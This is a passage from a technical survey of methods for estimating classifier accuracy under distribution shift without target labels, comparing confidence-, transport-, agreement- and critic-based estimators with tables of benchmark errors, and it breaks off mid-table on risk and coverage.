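Garg and colleagues trained image and text networks on source data and estimated their accuracy on many shifted targets. For ImageNet networks tested on naturally shifted versions of the dataset, the mean absolute error after temperature scaling was 6.0 points for average confidence, 5.8 for DoC and 0.8 for ATC with the entropy score. On digitally corrupted ImageNet photographs, the entropy score was off by 4.9 points and plain confidence by 2.5, so neither score was better on every shift.

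Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with COT and COTT. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points, with ATC using the entropy score. The Nonliving-26 rows come from BREEDS, the benchmark that also contains Living-17. BREEDS groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and can test a network on subgroups it never saw in training.

| Target | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | COTT |
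|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 6.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.1 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, new photographs and sketches | 8.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Nonliving-26, same subgroups | 19.3 | 18.4 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 31.4 | 30.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
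| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COTT had the lowest error on six of the nine targets, but a simpler method had lower error on both text tasks. COTT's advantage was largest where average confidence had the highest error.

*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) reports a harder test, with 18 to 259 networks per task and larger changes in the images. One of its tasks, PACS, is close to the company's case. The networks learn seven classes from photographs and then classify paintings, cartoons and sketches. The last column of the table shows ATC combined with a check of each input's distance from the training data.

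| Source and target | DoC | ATC | COT | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted versions | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Tissue slides to another site (PathMNIST) | 3.7 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 19.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 55.4 | 46.0 | 12.6 | 26.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) to house numbers | 61.4 | 49.5 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
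| Animals at new camera locations (iWildCam) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Cell images from new batches (RxRx1) | 7.5 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

An accuracy estimate that is off by 46 points is useless, even if the same method is off by only about 1 point on corrupted photographs. The errors of average thresholded confidence (ATC) were much smaller on sketches of ImageNet classes than on PACS, so how well it works depends on the task and the networks as well as on the change from photographs to drawings.

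### Overconfidence and unfamiliar subgroups

The large errors on PACS and on house numbers have the same explanation. Softmax probabilities measure how clearly an input falls on one side of the boundaries between classes, so an input unlike anything in the training data can still receive high confidence if it lies far from those boundaries. Average confidence and DoC then treat the network's prediction as probably correct, and ATC counts it as correct.

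Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check deals with this case. For each input, it finds the 25 training inputs with the closest representations in the network's second-to-last layer. If their average distance from the input is greater than for 99% of validation inputs, it counts the prediction as wrong, whatever the network's confidence. In the version shown in the table, each class has its own distance limit. The check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30% across tasks.

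The distance check still left an error of 26 points on PACS. It counts every distant input as wrong, which can be too pessimistic when a network classifies some unfamiliar images correctly. Roschewitz and Glocker warn that the check may reject too many inputs under such heavy shifts, but they prefer underestimating accuracy because a low estimate prompts someone to examine the system. COT did better on PACS, possibly because the networks assigned most drawings to a few classes, which COT's constraint would expose.

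New subgroups cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice because a photograph of an unfamiliar breed of dog still looks ordinary. Garg and colleagues found the problem on all four BREEDS datasets. On Nonliving-26, new subgroups raised ATC's estimation error from 10.3 to 18.3 points and that of average confidence from 16.1 to 29.9. Lu and colleagues found some targets from the same dataset where ATC estimated the network's error at about 10%, although the network was wrong on nearly every input.

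Fitting a correction on known shifts doesn't solve this. Garg and colleagues fitted DoC's line to labelled shifted data that contained the same subgroups as the source, then applied it to new subgroups in Living-17. The line reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without a fitted line. The relation between confidence and accuracy differed between the familiar and new subgroups.

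### Changed class proportions

COT and COTT have the opposite weakness. They estimate a higher error when a network predicts a class more often than expected, but that estimate is too high if the class really has become more common. In the table from Lu and colleagues, COTT's estimate for CivilComments was off by 4.7 points, the most of the five methods. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a change in class proportions, which made COTT overestimate the network's error.

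If the class proportions change and nothing else does, one can estimate the new proportions instead of assuming the old ones. Take two classes, and let TPR be the share of validation positives that the network classifies as positive and FPR the share of validation negatives that it classifies as positive. Under label shift, these rates are the same on the target. If the network classifies a share $q$ of the target as positive, the true share of positives $\pi$ satisfies $q=\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, so

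$$\pi=\frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}},\qquad \text{acc}=\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

In the earlier example of round-faced and long-nosed animals, the network labelled every cat correctly, so TPR was 1, and mislabelled a fifth of the dogs as cats, so FPR was 0.2. On the target it labelled 90% of the animals as cats. This gives $\pi$ = 87.5% and an accuracy of 97.5%, matching the result of reweighting the validation errors. The formula is wrong under covariate shift, where the accuracy in that example was 85%.

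The proofs by Moreo that link calibration and accuracy in two-class problems also cover class proportions. With a perfect estimator of class proportions, one again splits the target inputs by predicted class, and then estimates the share of positives $\hat\pi_+$ among the $n_+$ predicted positives and $\hat\pi_-$ among the $n_-$ predicted negatives. The accuracy is then

$$\frac{\hat\pi_+\,n_+ +(1-\hat\pi_-)\,n_-}{n_+ + n_-}$$

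The same equation can be used in reverse. Given the accuracy $a_+$ on the predicted positives and $a_-$ on the predicted negatives, the number of actual positives in the target is $a_+n_+ + (1-a_-)n_-$.

Moreo then replaced the perfect methods with existing ones and tested how well a method designed for one task could do another. For covariate shift, he trained classifiers on reviews from one website and gradually mixed in reviews from another. For label shift, he took ten tabular datasets and randomly varied the share of positive examples. The ranking of the methods nearly reversed between the two settings. When the task was to estimate class proportions, the best methods under covariate shift were among the worst under label shift, and vice versa.

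DoC was an exception, ranking fairly high under both kinds of shift when adapted to estimate class proportions. But Moreo used the version with a fitted line, and for the label-shift experiments he fitted the line on validation samples with varied class proportions, which prepared DoC for that kind of shift. Someone who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can't do this.

### Too little validation data

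The ten photographs in the example don't determine a single cut-off for ATC, because any value above .65 and up to .72 leaves two photographs below it. A cut-off of .655 gives an estimated accuracy of 70% on the drawings, .70 gives 60%, and .715 gives 50%. With thousands of validation inputs, the range of possible cut-offs becomes very narrow.

The problem returns when a method fits a separate cut-off for each class. Separate cut-offs can help, because a network is often more overconfident about some classes than others, and they reduced ATC's error on most of Roschewitz and Glocker's tasks. But they raised the error from 6.0 to 8.9 points on RxRx1, which has 1,139 classes, many with only a few validation images, and from 1.9 to 5.4 points on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs.

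Classes missing from the validation set are a bigger problem than classes with few examples. The iWildCam task has 182 animal classes, some of which don't occur in the validation set. Roschewitz and Glocker couldn't set distance limits for these classes, so they used the overall limit instead. They blame the gaps in the validation set for the result in the table, where the distance check raised ATC's error from 7.2 to 9.1 points.

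COT has few settings but is slow on large targets, because the time needed to solve the assignment problem grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Lu and colleagues therefore split large targets into batches of at most 10,000 inputs, which take about 10 seconds each, and average the estimates. Roschewitz and Glocker did the same and still needed more than 3,500 seconds on a processor for one ImageNet network, compared with 300 seconds for ATC with the distance check. ATC without the check is faster still because it only sorts and counts scores.

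### Scores built from the whole output matrix

Other methods compute a single score from all the network's outputs on the target, arranged in a matrix with one row per input and one column per class. In 2023, Deng, Suh and colleagues proposed using this matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The norm is large when the predictions are both confident and spread across the classes. If a network assigns ten inputs to "dog" with complete certainty, the norm is √10, or about 3.2. If it assigns five to "dog" and five to "cat", the norm is 2√5, or about 4.5. Like COT, the score therefore penalises a network that puts everything in one class. MaNo, a score from 2024, rescales the logits to reduce the effect of biased predictions and then takes a norm over all entries of the matrix.

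Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, use the energy of each input, which depends on all its logits $f_j(x)$ and not only on the largest:

$$Z(x)=-T\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature. Large logits give a low energy, and inputs that the network classifies correctly tend to have lower energies than those it gets wrong. On images with increasing amounts of artificial fog, the average energy rose as accuracy fell. Their score, meta-distribution energy, applies a softmax across the $N$ inputs of the target and takes the average negative logarithm, which simplifies to

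$$\text{MDE}=\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{Z(x_i)}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z(x_i)$$

Adding the same amount to every energy leaves this score unchanged, so it measures how unevenly the energies are spread, not how high they are. The score also grows with the number of inputs, and duplicating every input raises it by log 2. Comparing two targets therefore requires sets of the same size.

These scores have to be converted into accuracy estimates. Peng and colleagues do this by making many artificially shifted sets from labelled data, measuring the accuracy and the score on each, and fitting a straight line. They report rank correlations between score and accuracy above 0.98 on image tasks and above 0.84 on text tasks. These correlations show that the score ranks shifted sets well by accuracy, but the estimated percentage depends on the line. A line fitted on blurred and foggy photographs may not hold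 for drawings. DoC's line failed in this way on new subgroups.

### Adding a vision-language model

All the methods above rely on outputs of the network whose accuracy is being estimated. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which compares the network with a second model, either CLIP or SigLIP. These models were trained on large collections of images with text and can score how well an image matches each class name. FRAP works in four steps.

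1. Run both models on the target inputs, and choose a temperature for the vision-language model so that its probabilities resemble the network's as closely as possible overall.
2. For each input, average the two sets of probabilities, weighting each model by its confidence.
3. Score the input by multiplying the network's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adding up the products.
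4. Apply a cut-off to these scores, fitted on the validation set as in ATC.

Suppose the network gives a drawing a probability of .9 for "dog" and .1 for "cat". If CLIP gives .8 for "dog", the score is .78. If CLIP gives .8 for "cat" instead, the score falls to .56, and the drawing is more likely to count as an error.

Li and colleagues compared FRAP with the older methods on 18 targets, using networks saved at several stages of training. The mean absolute error, averaged over the targets, was 12.7 points for DoC, 12.3 for average confidence, 8.5 for ATC, 7.7 for COT and 6.7 for COTT. FRAP's error was 6.5 with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP.

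FRAP's average lead over COTT is tiny, but the two do well on different targets. On newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs, estimates from FRAP with CLIP were off by 2.1 points, while those from methods without a vision-language model were off by 7 to 13. On the four BREEDS targets with familiar subgroups, COTT was off by 2 to 4 points and FRAP by 7 to 9.

Li and colleagues also replaced the vision-language model with random probabilities, and the average error was 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's 8.5. This suggests that part of FRAP's advantage over ATC doesn't come from the information CLIP provides about the images. With SigLIP, a fixed temperature gave an average error of 5.7 points, lower than the 7.3 from the temperature that FRAP selects, but a user without target labels couldn't have known which to use.

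The ranking of the methods can also change from one study to another. For a network trained on handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues found an error of 14.8 points for average confidence and 3.5 for ATC. Li and colleagues trained a different kind of network on the same digits and found errors of 2.0 points for average confidence and 13.8 for ATC.

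## Estimating target accuracy from a pool of models

The estimates in the previous section come from a single network's outputs, and they are worst when that network is confidently wrong. A company that has several networks for the same task can also compare their predictions. If two networks name different objects in a drawing, at least one of them is wrong, and counting these disagreements requires no labels. The count is hard to turn into an accuracy estimate, however, because both networks can be wrong on the same drawing.

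### When disagreement equals error

In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of networks of the same design on separate datasets of the same size. The two networks disagreed on about as many new inputs as each of them got wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They call it the generalization disagreement equality (GDE):

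$$\mathbb{E}_{h,h'}\big[\text{share of inputs with } h(x)\neq h'(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\text{share of inputs with } h(x)\neq y\big]$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are networks from two runs of the same training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs. To use the equality, one retrains the network with a new seed and estimates its error rate by the disagreement rate on unlabelled inputs. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs without shift, networks with different initial weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images.

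Two networks that each err on a third of the inputs could disagree on none of them or on two thirds. Suppose each network has error rate $e$, both are wrong on a share $w$ of the inputs, and they give the same wrong answer on a share $c$ of those. The disagreement rate is then

$$2(e-w)+w(1-c)=2e-w(1+c)$$

This equals $e$ only if $w(1+c)=e$. With two classes, two wrong answers are always the same, so the equality holds only if each network shares exactly half of its errors with the other.

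Jiang and colleagues trace this balance to calibration. When the same training is run many times, each class has a vote share on each input, which is the share of runs that predict it. These vote shares are calibrated if, among the inputs where a share $q$ of the runs predict some class, a share $q$ belong to it. For example, on images that 80% of the runs call a dog and 20% call a cat, two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these images show dogs, on which a random run errs 20% of the time, and 20% show cats, on which it errs 80% of the time. The error rate is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, the same as the disagreement rate. The two rates are equal at every vote share, and so for the whole dataset.

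If calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed the class-aggregated calibration error,

$$\int_0^1\Big|\sum_k p\big(y=k,\ v_k(x)=q\big)-q\sum_k p\big(v_k(x)=q\big)\Big|\,dq$$

where $v_k(x)$ is the share of runs that predict class $k$ for input $x$. In the CIFAR-10 experiment this error was 0.098, and the actual gap was 0.030. The theorem covers the average over many runs. It doesn't explain why a single pair of networks usually comes close to that average, which Jiang and colleagues list as an open question.

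### Why shift breaks the equality

For disagreement between runs to estimate their error rate, the votes have to be calibrated on the target. Suppose that 80% of the runs call each drawing in a certain group a dog, but only half of these drawings show dogs. Two runs picked at random disagree on 32% of the drawings on average, while the average error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the calibration requires labelled target data, which defeats the purpose. Kirsch and Gal (2022) press this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They show that the expected disagreement on an input is $1-\sum_k v_k(x)^2$, which is the average error the ensemble's members would make if the vote shares were the true probabilities. Disagreement is therefore closely related to average confidence, and it too can be wrong when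 the ensemble is miscalibrated on the target data.

Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on unshifted images, and it was worse overall on the shifted ones. The bound is therefore loosest where it would be most useful. Even so, true error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which calibration doesn't explain.

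Jiang and colleagues tested the equality under shift on PACS, training networks on each of its four styles in turn. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately on nine of the twelve shifts between styles. The exceptions were the shifts from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. The company's shift from photographs to drawings closely resembles the first two.

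Roschewitz and Glocker measured these errors using three seeds for every training set-up. GDE's mean absolute error was 4.7 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 34.6 on the shift from handwritten digits to house numbers, and 42.4 on PACS networks trained on photographs. ATC, which needs only one network, had lower errors on eight of the twelve tasks where both were tested. Adding the distance check from the previous section reduced GDE's error on PACS to 27.8 points.

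### Agreement on the line

Raw disagreement fails under shift because networks may share more or fewer errors than the equality requires. With a large pool of networks, one can correct for this using accuracy-on-the-line, a regularity that Miller and colleagues described in 2021. They plotted the source accuracy of many different models against their target accuracy and found that, on many benchmarks, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. With the line's slope and intercept, one could compute any model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels.

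In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks make the same prediction on source and target data. Wherever the networks' source and target accuracies fell on a line, their agreement rates did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Since agreement needs no labels, one can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

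1. For every pair of networks in the pool, compute the agreement on the validation set and on the target.
2. Convert each agreement to the probit scale. The probit of a share is the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 95% becomes 1.64. Miller and colleagues used this scale because the points fit a line better on it.
3. Fit a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ through the points, with source agreement on the horizontal axis and target agreement on the vertical axis.
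4. Check how closely the points follow the line. If they scatter widely, don't trust the estimate.
5. Apply the line to the source accuracy of each network.

With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit and $\Phi$ for its inverse, the last step is

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{t}(h)=\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{s}(h))+b\big)$$

Suppose the line has slope 0.8 and intercept −0.4, and a network classifies 95% of the validation photographs correctly. The probit of 95% is 1.645, and 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.4 = 0.916. Converting back gives an estimated target accuracy of 82%.

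Baek and colleagues call this simple version ALine-S. It uses a network's target predictions only to help fit the line, so two networks with the same source accuracy always get the same estimate, even if one disagrees with the rest of the pool much more on the target.

ALine-D uses the target agreements of each network directly. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, the intercept cancels out, and for any two networks $h$ and $h'$

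$$\frac{z_t(h)+z_t(h')}{2}=\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{agr}_t(h,h')\big)+a\left(\frac{z_s(h)+z_s(h')}{2}-\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{agr}_s(h,h')\big)\right)$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the probits of source and target accuracy, and $\text{agr}_s$ and $\text{agr}_t$ are the agreements. Everything on the right can be computed without target labels. Each pair gives one equation with two unknown accuracies, so three networks give three equations with three unknowns. Larger pools give more equations than unknowns, and one picks the accuracies that fit them best by least squares.

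Suppose networks A, B and C are right on 95%, 93% and 90% of the photographs, and a larger pool gives the same line as before.

| Pair | Agreement on photographs | Agreement on drawings expected from the line | Observed agreement on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 94% | 80% | 78% |
| A and C | 91% | 75% | 73% |
| B and C | 90% | 73% | 74% |

ALine-S gives 82%, 78% and 73% for A, B and C. But A agrees with both of the others less than the line predicts, while B and C agree with each other slightly more than it predicts. ALine-D solves the three equations and gives 78%, 78% and 74%, so the company would no longer prefer A to B.

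The bracket on the right of the equation is the gap between accuracy and agreement on the source. GDE requires the gap to be zero, while ALine-D only requires the target gap to be $a$ times the source gap. For most pairs of different networks the source gap isn't zero, and validation labels are enough to measure it.

### Where the line holds

Baek and colleagues tested more than 20 benchmarks, with pools of 36 to 467 networks. The table covers the eight shifts they examined most closely. $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow the line, and 1 is a perfect fit. The last four columns give mean absolute errors in percentage points. "Agreement alone" uses the agreement between two networks as an estimate of their average accuracy.

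| Target | Accuracy line: slope ($R^2$) | Agreement line: slope ($R^2$) | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected) | 0.84 (0.999) | 0.86 (0.997) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected) | 0.77 (0.999) | 0.84 (0.996) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected) | 0.95 (0.997) | 0.97 (0.993) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
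| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.83 (0.995) | 0.87 (0.996) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.76 (0.974) | 0.77 (0.974) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Satellite images, other years and regions (fMoW) | 0.95 (0.998) | 0.95 (0.995) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.37 (0.263) | 0.38 (0.226) | 8.3 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Animals at new camera locations (iWildCam) | 0.70 (0.738) | 0.41 (0.424) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

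The first six targets follow the line, but the last two don't. On CIFAR-10.2 the two slopes differ by more than chance would explain, and ALine's error is 3.9 points, the highest of the six. ATC does about as well as ALine-D on most of the six, though Baek and colleagues reported the better of ATC's results with and without temperature scaling. ALine's clearest advantage is on weak networks, where ATC tends to fail.

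On the last two targets, ALine-D still beats ATC, but its error is around 5 points. Baek and colleagues present ALine-D as better than earlier methods even where the linear trend does not hold, but on iWildCam average confidence had a slightly lower error than ALine-D, at 4.5 points.

The pattern also holds for text. For 99 question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on Amazon reviews, ALine-D's average error was 2.8 points on the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer. But the pattern seems to be limited to neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, the accuracies of random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older models fell on the same line as those of the networks, but their agreements followed lines with different slopes. Nobody has explained why neural networks are different.

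Fitting the agreement line works as a warning only if agreement and accuracy follow the same pattern. Baek and colleagues observed this on these benchmarks and don't claim it is universal. Like the tests for harmful shift, the line can't be used to detect concept shift.

### Bounding the error with a critic

An accuracy estimate that is right on average can still be far too optimistic for a particular shift. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) therefore aims for an upper limit on the error. Its method, DIS², needs only one network trained in advance. Like Detectron, it then trains a second classifier to disagree with that network on the target data, but it uses the disagreement to bound the error rate rather than to detect a harmful shift.

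The rival, which they call a critic, is a second classifier $h'$ that should agree with the network $h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two disagreement rates:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\text{dis}_t(h,h')-\text{dis}_s(h,h')$$

If $y^*$ is the true labelling, then disagreeing with $y^*$ is the same as making an error, so the target error is exactly the source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody can compute $\Delta(h,y^*)$ without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic, which is trained to make the discrepancy large, reaches at least as large a value as the true labelling does, since nobody chose the true labels to make the network look bad. The target error is then at most

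$$\text{err}_s(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_s+4n_t)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_s n_t}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of held-out source and target inputs and $\hat\Delta$ is the discrepancy measured on them. The square root allows for sampling error.

Suppose the network errs on 10% of 5,000 validation photographs. The critic disagrees with it on 12% of them and on 45% of 5,000 drawings. The discrepancy is 33 points, and for $\delta$ = 1% the sampling term adds 4.8, so the error on the drawings should be at most about 48%. With 68 target images, the sampling term alone would be at least 18 points. Some of the benchmark shifts had that few target images.

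The critic is a linear classifier that takes the network's internal features or its logits as input. Training it to agree on the source uses the standard classification loss, with the network's predictions as labels. For the target, Rosenfeld and Garg designed a new loss:

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\ln\!\left(1+\exp\!\Big(z_{\hat y}-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat y}z_c\Big)\right)$$

Here $z_c$ is the critic's logit for class $c$, $\hat y$ is the network's prediction and $C$ is the number of classes. The loss falls as the critic's logit for $\hat y$ drops relative to the average of its other logits. Some earlier losses could become very small while the critic still agreed with the network, which would make the discrepancy, and therefore the bound, too low. To keep the bound conservative, one trains the critic several times with different settings and keeps the version with the largest discrepancy on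 held-out data.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including DomainNet, BREEDS and Camelyon17. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points, and how often the true error was no higher than the method's estimate. They reported results separately for networks from domain-adversarial training, which uses unlabelled target data to make the network's features for source and target inputs hard to tell apart.

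| Method | Other training: mean absolute error | True error within the figure | Domain-adversarial: mean absolute error | True error within the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 10.8 | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% | 8.1 | 18% |
| DIS² on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| DIS² on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75% |
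| DIS² on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 6.4 | 42% |

The older methods overestimated accuracy on most shifts. DIS² on logits almost never did so for ordinary networks, but its estimates were off by 15 points on average. Rosenfeld and Garg also shifted or scaled the older estimates to make them more conservative. The adjusted estimates were still too high more often than intended on datasets not used for the adjustment, and their average errors were larger than that of DIS².

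The failures under domain-adversarial training occur because the critic's only input is the network's logits. If the logits for drawings look just like those for photographs, the critic can't disagree with the network on the drawings without also disagreeing on the photographs, so the discrepancy stays near zero however many drawings the network gets wrong. The same would happen with any network that gives unfamiliar drawings the same confident outputs as familiar photographs.

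Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from the sampling term, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The 98.9% therefore describes past results on known benchmarks, and unlabelled data can't confirm the assumption for a new shift. The assumption does have the advantage that one can reason about it in advance, and Rosenfeld and Garg used it alone to predict the trouble with domain-adversarial training.

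### Retraining on the network's own predictions

In 2022 Yu, Yang and colleagues proposed another method for a single network, called the projection norm. It uses the network to label the target inputs, trains a new network on those labels, and measures the distance between the new network's weights and those of a network trained on the source data. The larger the distance, the higher the expected error. The idea is that if the target predictions are reliable, training on them should have much the same effect as training on the source data.

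Baek and colleagues compared the projection norm with ALine-D on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using one network and every type and severity of corruption. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.98 for the projection norm and 0.995 for ALine-D, which had 29 other networks to draw on. Both are very high, but corrupted photographs are among the easier shifts for almost every method. Like the scores built from the output matrix, the projection norm has to be converted into a percentage using labelled shifted data.

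### How many models it takes

ALine-D needs at least three networks. Baek and colleagues varied the size of the pool and found that fewer than 15 networks were enough for good estimates when the line held. On ImageNet-V2, the estimation error was about 2.5 points with the smallest pool. Mixing architectures lowered the error on CIFAR-10.1 and on foggy images but raised it on the satellite images. Miller and colleagues found shifts where networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained from scratch, so a pool that mixes the two may not produce a single line.

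Roschewitz and Glocker argue that pool methods don't suit someone who has only the final model, such as an outside auditor. Some pool methods also need much more computation than others, because they train a new ensemble for every target set. Roschewitz and Glocker left one of these out of their comparison because it would have required training over 3,000 ensembles.

Baek and colleagues reduce the compute needed by saving copies of one network during training and using them as the pool. With copies saved every five passes through the training data, ALine-D's error on CIFAR-10.1 was 2.2 points. With copies of an ImageNet network saved every pass, its error on ImageNet-V2 was 3.6 points. Both errors are somewhat higher than with independent networks, and a company that hasn't kept the copies has to train again.

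### Models that are wrong together

Agreement can't reveal an error that every model makes. If all the company's networks learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels and call a husky a wolf, they will agree on every drawing of a husky and all be wrong. ALine corrects for shared errors that already show up on the validation photographs, but not for those that appear only after the shift, so its estimate will be too high.

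Measuring agreement among large language models from different developers may not avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and each model picked at random among the three wrong ones, the figure would be 33%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers and architectures.

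The disagreement rate between two models can underestimate their error rate when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misclassifies 40 of 100 drawings, and both are wrong on 30 of them. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 30, they disagree on 32 drawings, so the estimate is 8 points too low. If they are wrong on the same 40 drawings, and still give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, they disagree on only 16, and the estimate is 24 points too low.

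Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often, so the researchers built a measure that compares the overlap in two models' mistakes with the overlap expected by chance given their accuracies. By this measure, language models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable. If the trend continues, agreement between strong models will be weaker evidence that they are right. Both studies used questions with known answers rather than shifted data, so they don't show how much the overlap changes under shift.

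### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

ALine also depends on source and target accuracy rising together. On Camelyon17, networks with the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies, which could be predicted from the low $R^2$ of the agreement line.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that noisy training labels combined with many irrelevant input features can also reverse the correlation, so that the networks with the highest source accuracy have the lowest target accuracy. More training data didn't fix the problem and sometimes made it worse. When the correlation is negative, a company that chose its network by validation accuracy would pick one of the worst for the drawings.

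Shifts that break accuracy-on-the-line may be more common in practice than in the benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) examines why the line appears so often. Networks often rely on shortcuts, such as a grassy background for dogs, and a shift that breaks a shortcut should do the most harm to the networks that rely on it most. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance and shows that the line disappears when they hold. Most of the popular benchmarks it audits still show the line, which suggests that their shifts leave the shortcuts largely intact. ALine's low errors were measured on benchmarks of the same general kind. Baek and colleagues knew of reports of negative correlations but left them for future study, so their experiments don't show whether the agreement line would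 reveal a negative correlation.

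## Finding the individual predictions that are wrong

An accuracy estimate doesn't show the company which drawings a person should check. Failure prediction gives each prediction a score that should be higher when the prediction is right. The company picks a threshold, accepts the predictions that score above it and sends the rest to a person. The standard score is the network's confidence, which most papers call the maximum softmax probability.

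### Wrong predictions and unusual inputs

Failure prediction is easy to confuse with out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a network that tells apes from bears. The network may correctly classify an ape of a breed that was absent from training, yet misclassify an ordinary photograph of a bear. An out-of-distribution detector should flag the ape and pass the bear, but the user needs the bear flagged and the ape passed.

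The two tasks have the same answer when the input belongs to none of the network's classes. A network that can only predict "ape" or "bear" must be wrong about an image of a meerkat or a house number.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, most papers on out-of-distribution detection say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether a method can separate one dataset from another. Under covariate shift, the second test has no clear right answer, because there is no definite point at which fog makes a photograph an outlier. But anyone with the label can check whether the network named the object correctly.

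### Risk and coverage

Suppose the network is wrong on three of the ten drawings from the earlier example, those with confidences of .92, .71 and .58. The company could accept only the most confident prediction, or the two most confident, and so on. Coverage is the share of predictions the company accepts, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.

| Drawings accepted | Confidence of the last one | Its prediction | Risk | Risk if the three errors came last |
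|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .98 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | .92 | wrong | 50% | 0% |
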